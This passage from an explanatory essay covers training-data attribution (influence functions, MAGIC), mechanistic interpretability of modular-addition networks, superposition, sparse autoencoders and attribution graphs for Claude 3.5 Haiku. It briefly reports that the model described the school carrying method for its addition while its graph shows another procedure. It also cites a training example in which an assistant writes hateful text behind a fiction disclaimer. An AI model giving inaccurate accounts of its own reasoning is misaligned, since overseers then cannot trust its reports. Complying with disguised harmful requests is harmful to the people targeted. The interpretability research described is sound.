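The estimates also rank (1, 4) as the most influential example, although leaving out (2, 2) changes the prediction twice as much. Because (2, 2) supplies two thirds of the curvature, the curvature of the whole dataset is a poor approximation of the curvature that remains without it. This error is usually small when there are millions of examples and none of them supplies a large share of the curvature.

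An example's influence also depends on the engineers' choices. If we minimise the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squared errors, w is 1 with or without (1, 4), so that example has no influence.

### Scaling the estimate and checking it

Influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s, estimate how a model's output would change if a training example were removed. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining without the example.

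Unlike that classifier, deep networks don't have the single best setting of weights that the formula assumes. In Network A, the error on (1, 1) and the slope of that error are both zero after training, so the formula gives an influence of zero, although leaving out the example would change the output from 0 to 1. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions for neural networks often poorly match the effect of retraining without an example. They come closer to what is roughly the effect of adjusting the trained network while keeping its weights and other outputs near their present values.

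The other obstacle is size, since the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. Other methods replace each gradient with a shorter list of random combinations of its entries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed these lists further, which let them search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

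To check such estimates, experimenters remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the network each time, and compare the actual changes in an output with the predicted ones. The usual score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in the right order and 0 is no better than chance. On a small language model, Li and colleagues measured 0.39 for EK-FAC and at most 0.34 for their own, much faster method. They also tested the effect of removing single examples. From a set of 1,024, they removed 50 one at a time, retrained with 50 different random seeds, and found a correlation of about 0.40.

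*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a newer and far more accurate method. It works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's importance would have altered the final output, without assuming that training reached a minimum. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, their predictions scored 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, they scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

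*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.995 with the same technique on a language model with 92 million parameters. The score for the paper's image classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when 5% of the data was removed instead of 1%. As with the three points, a straight-line estimate becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates.

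The exact calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every output. Chen and colleagues needed fewer runs because they applied it to combinations of outputs, but with 100 runs for 500 outputs, the score for the language model dropped to about 0.55. The high scores for language models also apply only to fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that any method is this accurate for a large model's pretraining, when most of its learning happens.

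### Which documents influence a language model

Early studies found that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer often don't state the fact. Grosse and colleagues found that influence became more abstract in larger models, but that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), later work on tracing facts found that highly influential passages don't always state the fact, though they do so more often as models grow.

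These studies could not establish whether the estimates were wrong or the models had learned from unexpected texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of texts and the other on the same collection without the sentences that seemed necessary for some ability. For words such as "any" and "anymore", which usually need a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on a grammar test from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the model trained on the full collection had learned the rule from those sentences.

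For each fact, the researchers removed every sentence that named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, if that one was fairly rare. By contrast with the earlier results, accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Some answers improved; without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model no longer ranked Warsaw above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

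Among the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact that only the fully trained model had learned, 19% named both things in the fact and 66% named only one. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." This is partly an artefact, since the scoring method favours very short texts. But a model can also get a question right because it has seen one name often and tends to give it as an answer. In that case, sentences with only that name are real causes of the answer.

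A training example can influence a model's answer without resembling the question. Li and colleagues compared influence estimates with a search for examples that produce similar activations. The search found texts that looked more relevant than those from an older influence method. But when they trained the model a little more on each set of texts, the older method's texts raised the probability of the model's answer almost four times as much.

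### When no single example matters

Suppose we fit y = wx to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). We get w = 1, and we would get the same value if we left out any one or two of the points. Each point therefore has an influence of zero, even though only these points determined w. This is the same problem as with the two assassins, because the remaining training examples act as backups for any we leave out.

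Large text collections contain many such backups, because many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. TRAK, a popular attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. The share found by EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%.

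Much of this failure came from how the methods calculate their scores. They average over all the words in a document, though only a few words express the fact. They also use an error whose slope is close to zero for any word that the model already predicts with high probability, the same problem as with Network A and (1, 1). Yu and colleagues changed the error and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%.

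Better scores don't remove the causal problem, however. If a model learns the same fact from 50 documents, leaving out any one of them will probably change nothing, even if a method correctly finds all 50. The documents cause the output as a group, and the group's effect can't be found by adding up the effects of the individual documents, which may all be zero.

Some effects are spread over far more than 50 documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and co-workers, who looked for the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

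### Random seeds and missing data

The influence of a training example also depends on chance. If Network A's last weight starts at −1, leaving out (1, 1) changes the final output for that input by 1. If the weight starts at 0, the output changes by 2, and if it starts at −2, the output doesn't change. In practice, a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so leaving out the same example can change an output in one training run and not in another.

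Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no fact about the data can explain why two training runs on the same data differ. They therefore keep the random seed fixed and ask how a particular model would have turned out with other data. That is the right question for explaining an output of that model, but the answer may not hold for another model trained on the same data with a different seed.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ask instead how a training example changes the whole range of outputs that different seeds would produce. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. Some methods also give steadier scores than others. In *f-INE* (2025), a new method's scores varied 64% less across three seeds than an earlier method's.

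All of these methods need the training data, and the most accurate also need a record of the training run. Li and colleagues could study their two largest models because the developers had published the fine-tuning data. Many companies release a model's weights but not its data, so outsiders can carry out every intervention described in the last section but cannot use these methods to find which training examples an output came from.

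### Does a list of examples explain the output?

On Lewis's account, citing a training example explains an output at least in part, because it gives some of the output's causal history. Woodward's account requires more, but a well-tested estimate of the example's effect can meet its requirements. "Network A outputs 0 for (1, 1), and not 1, because its training included that example" is a good causal explanation if the weight started at −1.

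The training data don't explain how the network arrives at 0. The textbook's copy of Network A has hand-chosen weights and no training history, yet it computes the answer exactly as a trained copy would. Once we know the weights and the input, the training data add nothing to the explanation of how the output came about. They help explain why a trained copy has these weights.

A list also doesn't show which features of the examples mattered. Matlin and colleagues distinguish which data contributed to a behaviour from what explains their contribution, and the toxicity experiment shows why. The high scores came from common function words, odd tokens in harmless documents, and passages that really were toxic. When Coalson's group singled out the toxic passages and discouraged the model from learning them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of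 fluency. "The model is toxic because it learned from passages of this kind" explains much more than a list of documents, since it also covers documents the model has never seen.

Most rankings of training examples by influence are not tested by retraining the model. Li and colleagues found a single fine-tuning example that ranked first for many different questions on sensitive subjects. In this example, a user asks for a hateful monologue under the pretence of fiction, and the assistant writes it after adding a disclaimer. They suggest that the model learned from this example to add a disclaimer and comply. Testing this explanation would require replacing the assistant's answer with a refusal, retraining the model, and checking whether its answers to the other questions change.

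## Mechanisms in small networks that have been fully worked out

To explain how Network A's weights turn the input (1, 1) into 0, we have to say what the network's parts do. Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation of this kind in very small networks, especially one that adds numbers.

### Parts, activities and organisation

The best-known account of mechanistic explanation is in a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. They describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some phenomenon, from set-up conditions to an end state. In the earlier example of protein-making, the ribosome is an entity and binding to messenger RNA is an activity. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen give a similar account in terms of parts, their functions and their organisation.

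A mechanism differs from a heap in how its parts are organised. Swapping two grains of sand doesn't change a sandpile's weight, but swapping two of a clock's wheels stops the clock. Network A is like the clock, because swapping the weights 1 and −2 on the connections to its output changes its output for (1, 0) from 1 to −2.

Craver also requires a complete mechanistic explanation to describe every part and activity that makes a difference, so a diagram with a box labelled "processing" is unfinished. But Machamer and his co-authors let the explanation stop at parts that scientists in the field find unproblematic, so it doesn't have to go down to atoms. For a network, a reasonable stopping point is a unit that multiplies, adds and applies a ReLU.

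### How researchers look for a mechanism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. The division of labour among a network's units develops during training, so nobody can look it up in the design. They recommend three steps that biologists already use. Decomposition breaks an ability into simpler sub-tasks, localisation assigns each sub-task to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from those parts.

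Chris Olah and his colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each unit in the early layers, they generated an image that strongly activated it, and used the images to sort the units into families, such as detectors of lines or colour contrasts. They then followed the weights backwards from units that seemed to detect curves. Units that respond to small striped patterns feed into line detectors and rough curve detectors, which in turn feed into the final curve detectors. The researchers also tested the curve detectors on artificial images, to rule out the possibility that they responded only to particular curved objects.

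Finally, one member of the group set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, makes a similar case and uses the curve detectors to answer the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who thinks a map of a network's components would not help much, because its units are tiny, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers can choose larger components, such as the whole curve circuit. Critics also object that networks can't be decomposed because they spread each function over many units. Kästner and Crook answer that the relevant parts needn't match single units or layers, and that how far a given network can be decomposed is an empirical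 question. They are more hopeful about networks than about brains because researchers know every weight in a network and can perform any experiment on it.

They also describe a practical benefit. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could mistake an apple labeled "phone" for a phone. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it.

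Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of networks. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not any search tools or other software built around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist, not to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from input to output step by step without gaps, and a falsifiable one could fail a test.

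Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate steps also match the activations in the network's successive layers.

### Counting and comparing

Network A counts its inputs and Network B compares them. The earlier descriptions of how their units do this are complete if we accept the arithmetic of a single unit as basic. Two networks can therefore behave identically on all four XOR inputs but have different mechanisms. If we remove the second hidden unit from each, Network A gives the wrong output only for (1, 1), and Network B only for (0, 1).

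The claim that Network A compares its inputs is behaviourally faithful on the four XOR inputs, because a comparison gives the right output for each. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because if A compared its inputs, no hidden unit would be active at (1, 1), but the hidden activations there are 2 and 1.

Recomposition may not reveal this mistake. The person could build Network B to test the claim, see that it gives the same outputs as Network A in all four cases, and conclude that they had understood A. Kästner and Crook call rebuilding the curve circuit a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. Rebuilding XOR is a severe test only if we also compare the hidden activations or try an input like (0.5, 0.5), for which the two mechanisms give different outputs.

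### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism that a network learned in training, without anyone designing it. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

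The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU units. The inputs carry no information about size or order, so 37 and 38 are two different symbols. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

From the trained weights, they worked out an algorithm that uses waves. Let w stand for 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network first turns each input into a point on a circle:

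a → (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b → (cos(wb), sin(wb))

It then combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Geometrically, this adds the two angles. Millière and Buckner describe the algorithm as representing numbers by rotations and then composing the rotations. Lastly, the network scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

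cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 here only when c is the right answer.

We can do this by hand for addition modulo 4, where each number is a quarter turn further round the circle.

| Number | cos | sin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |

To add 3 and 2, we first find the cosine of the combined angle, 0·(−1) − (−1)·0 = 0, and then its sine, (−1)·(−1) + 0·0 = 1. The score of each candidate c is therefore 0·cos + 1·sin, with the cosine and sine taken from the row for c. The candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 1, 0 and −1, so the answer is 1, the candidate with the highest score. This is correct because 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

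With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. The trained network therefore uses five circles, with the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The table shows this for 100 + 50, comparing the right answer, 37, with the wrong answer 45.

| Frequency k | Score of 37 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
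| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart sit next to each other on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At that frequency, 45 and 37 are therefore hard to distinguish. At frequency 35, they are on almost opposite sides of the circle, so the total clearly distinguishes them.

### Testing the explanation

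Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm against the network in several ways. The weights from the ReLU units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.44 million, one for every combination of a, b and c.

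They also used ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the activity had been making the predictions worse. Removing the ten patterns from the activity of the ReLU units instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

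Another test replaced the activations of individual ReLU units with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 units, the formula accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the activation. Replacing all 433 raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

This is far more evidence than most explanations of networks have, but it doesn't quite meet Craver's demand for no gaps. The test left the other 79 units unchanged. The trigonometric identities also require the network to multiply cosines and sines, and a ReLU unit can only add up its inputs and cut off negative totals. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products appear in the activity of the ReLU units, but did not fully explain how they get there.

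### What the mechanism explains about training

The network soon got all its training examples right but failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network would use, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circular mechanism formed, though accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy improved suddenly after 9,400 passes, while the memorised answers were disappearing.

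Weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, caused the disappearance. The circular mechanism needs less total weight than a store of memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. This explains why the improvement came late and looked sudden, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would happen.

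*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the structure can be present in networks that never succeed. Some networks trained on heavily mislabelled data had an accuracy of 0.40%. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves from these networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8%. The recomposition succeeded, but the rebuilt mechanism can't explain the original networks' answers, since almost all of them were wrong, so finding a mechanism's parts in a network doesn't show that they produce its behaviour.

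### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name Clock to the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues, because it adds angles. In a network whose attention was fixed rather than learned, they found a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the inputs on circles, but then takes the point halfway between them. In the example modulo 4, the number 3 is at (0, −1) and 2 is at (−1, 0), so the midpoint is (−0.5, −0.5), at an angle of 225 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, the position of the number 1. Unlike the Clock, which has to multiply its inputs, the Pizza needs only absolute values. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as they do in Network B.

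The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. In the Pizza the score of the right answer therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

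Several circles compensate for this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

When the fixed-attention network had only one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can thus fit the outputs fairly well, because both formulas contain the same cosine. So the 95% fit in the network that adds modulo 113 strongly supports the final scoring step, but is much weaker evidence of how the network combined the inputs before that.

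In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the Clock occurs at all. They examined the signals that reach the ReLU units in Zhong's two trained networks. If the supposed Clock network added angles at that stage, the signals for each frequency would lie on the rim of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza do. After studying hundreds of circuits, the researchers concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

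*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) redescribes all these solutions as one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A prime like 113 can't be split into smaller factors, as 91 can be split into 7 and 13, but each circle can still narrow the answer down to a group of neighbouring candidates. In the table for 100 + 50, frequency 14 leaves both 37 and 45 as candidates, and frequency 35 rules out 45.

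This account also helps explain how the network gets the effect of multiplication without multiplying its inputs directly. Each ReLU unit in the first layer receives the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. Squaring a sum u + v produces the product term 2uv, and cutting off the negative part of a sum of waves has a similar effect. The unit responds most strongly to a group of input pairs whose sums are close together on its circle.

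The account also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for transformers and for simpler networks. But they could not explain why a network with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of its inputs uses about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while networks with an additional layer or a trainable encoding use only a handful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks in yet another way, as combining units with different waves by majority vote.

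It is less clear how far such mechanisms extend to other tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and co-workers replicated the result for 113 and proposed a general version of the algorithm that would also cover tasks such as combining two reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander's group then analyzed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

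Earlier researchers who studied networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 found a confusing mixture of all frequencies and suspected a less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had looked for the wrong kind of wave, and that the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 5, 2³ equals 3 and 2² equals 4. To multiply 3 by 4, we add the exponents modulo 4, and 3 + 2 = 5 leaves a remainder of 1. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

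Part of the disagreement about addition concerns how much detail a description should include. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. Researchers agree on what these networks compute, and mostly agree on the circles and the final scores. They disagree about the algorithm that gets from the circles to the scores. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out, many circuits can implement the same algorithm, so the Clock and the Pizza may be two algorithms or two implementations of one.

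If we leave out enough detail, even Networks A and B have the same mechanism, since each adds up weighted inputs, applies two ReLUs and combines the results. But we can't use that description to predict what either network will do with (0.5, 0.5). The account based on remainders is also abstract, but experiments can test its predictions. We still need a more detailed account to predict which pairs a particular network is most likely to get wrong, because that depends on whether the network uses midpoints.

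### Whether a network contains a mechanism at all

Páez denies that any of this describes a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver identify entities and activities by their physical properties, including where and when they occur, while the units of a network are mathematical. Páez argues that describing what the units are for doesn't help either, because on the new mechanist account a part has a function only through its activities in an underlying mechanism.

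Rabiza concedes much of this. Computers usually simulate a network with operations on large tables of numbers, so no separate physical object corresponds to each unit. A complete mechanistic explanation would also have to describe the hardware. He therefore calls descriptions of networks "mechanism sketches", a term from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver for explanations that leave out some of the structure. A sketch still constrains the hardware. For example, any machine that runs Network A must have physical states that distinguish an activation of 1 from an activation of 2.

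Rabiza also appeals to Piccinini's idea of a functional mechanism, whose parts have the function of manipulating symbols or numbers according to rules. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, is a mechanism in this sense even if nobody builds one. This reply is weaker than the first, which is about machines that actually run, because Páez could say that an unbuilt machine has only fictional parts.

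Suppose an engineer builds Network A twice, once as a program on a laptop and once as a circuit board with a separate component for each unit. The board satisfies even the strict definition, because its components have locations and pass currents to one another. We would explain how it computes XOR by describing the same counting procedure, with components in place of units. The laptop goes through the same steps, and overwriting a stored activation has the same effect as changing the matching current on the board. Páez can reserve the word "mechanism" for the board, but the same explanation describes how both compute XOR.

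His objection does raise a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability. They say ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities, but they also call networks abstract mathematical objects. Taken literally, their definition excludes every explanation of a network. It makes more sense if "ontic" means that the parts must exist in the running program, where an experimenter can find and change them.

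An explanation of a network can safely leave out the hardware only if the hardware does the arithmetic exactly. When rounding makes a language model give different answers to the same prompt, an explanation that describes only ideal units cannot account for the difference.

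## Mechanisms in large language models

Nanda and colleagues could understand the network that adds modulo 113 because a few waves accounted for almost all of its output weights. A large language model does thousands of jobs with the same weights, so researchers first have to work out what its parts are. Most single units, also called neurons, are poor candidates because they have no one recognisable job. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that might respond to city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names.

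### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. The layer could represent two features with one neuron for each, but training may not arrange them that way. If one feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features. Later layers can still separate the features perfectly, because the directions are at right angles. A polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several features, is therefore not proof that a network has more features than neurons, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

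Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and applying a ReLU.

| Features present | Activations | Sums for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
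|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference. Two features together come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Two or more features coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000 if each is independently present in 1% of inputs, but in half of all inputs if each is present 50% of the time. Packing in extra features therefore causes few errors when the features are rare, as most topics and names are in ordinary text.

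Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies it in small artificial networks. The paper describes superposition as likely to occur in real networks, but the geometry as much less certain. If superposition does occur in real networks, single units are the wrong parts to study, because switching off a unit like the first one in the example would disturb all three features at once.

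### Looking for better parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, the d's are directions that the SAE learns, and each z measures how strongly its direction is present. There are many more directions than units. Training minimises the error of the approximation while limiting how many directions the SAE can use at once.

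Suppose that only one of the three features in the example is present at a time. The activations then lie on three lines running out from the centre. An SAE that has learned the three true directions needs only one of them to describe each point. If it used the horizontal and vertical directions instead, it would need both to describe feature 2. Training the SAE to use few directions for each point therefore leads it to the true features, at least in this simple case.

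To find out what a learned direction represents, people read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them and write a label. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate this slow step.

SAEs describe the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes them. A transcoder describes this computation by predicting the output of a block of neurons from its input, using a few active features in place of the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The paper develops the method on a small 18-layer language model and also applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in October 2024. The largest transcoder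 for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.

With these features in place of the neurons, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features led to a particular output. Each arrow shows the activation of one feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to another, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The graph for Network A on the input (1, 1) is very small. The first hidden unit contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the output, the second contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, and the total is 0. A language model's graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with little influence and group similar features by hand.

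The transcoder is only approximately right, so the researchers add a correction for each prompt that makes up the difference. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model. Because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers intervene on the features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

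### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to poems, medical questions, refusals and arithmetic. Arithmetic is the easiest case to check because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and record exactly when each feature was active.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph divides into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

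The features for pairs work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs some intermediate step like this. Suppose a single feature took the two numbers as separate inputs and was active exactly when their sum was 5. Its total input would be f(a) + g(b), and it would be active when this total was positive. But

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

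If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The same reasoning showed why XOR needs a hidden layer.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features in turn. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the path for the size of the answer mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. Reversing the features for the pair 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. These results support the claim that the model computes the size and the last digit separately.

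The pair feature is also active in text without sums. In one example, the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is much stronger evidence than another test on the original prompt, because nobody had built the explanation to fit citations.

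When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for its original answer shows a different procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

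One large omission from the graphs is attention. They take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one position in the text to another but not why it moved. For example, the model correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option and represents text following the letter B, but it did not show why the model picked out 1945. Anthropic researchers have since extended the graphs to cover attention, but many questions about attention remain open.

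The corrections for reconstruction error leave another gap in the explanation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one case, a prompt disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost everything in the graph for those words was correction, so researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs also show only active features, although inactive features can matter. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default. Features for well-known people switch them off. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know that the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented name, Michael Batkin.

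Even the arrows that do appear may not match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they changed an activation in both the replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. Without the corrections for each prompt, the replacement for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original in only half of their test cases. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each link in a long chain of arrows needs to be tested separately.

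### Do the features belong to the model?

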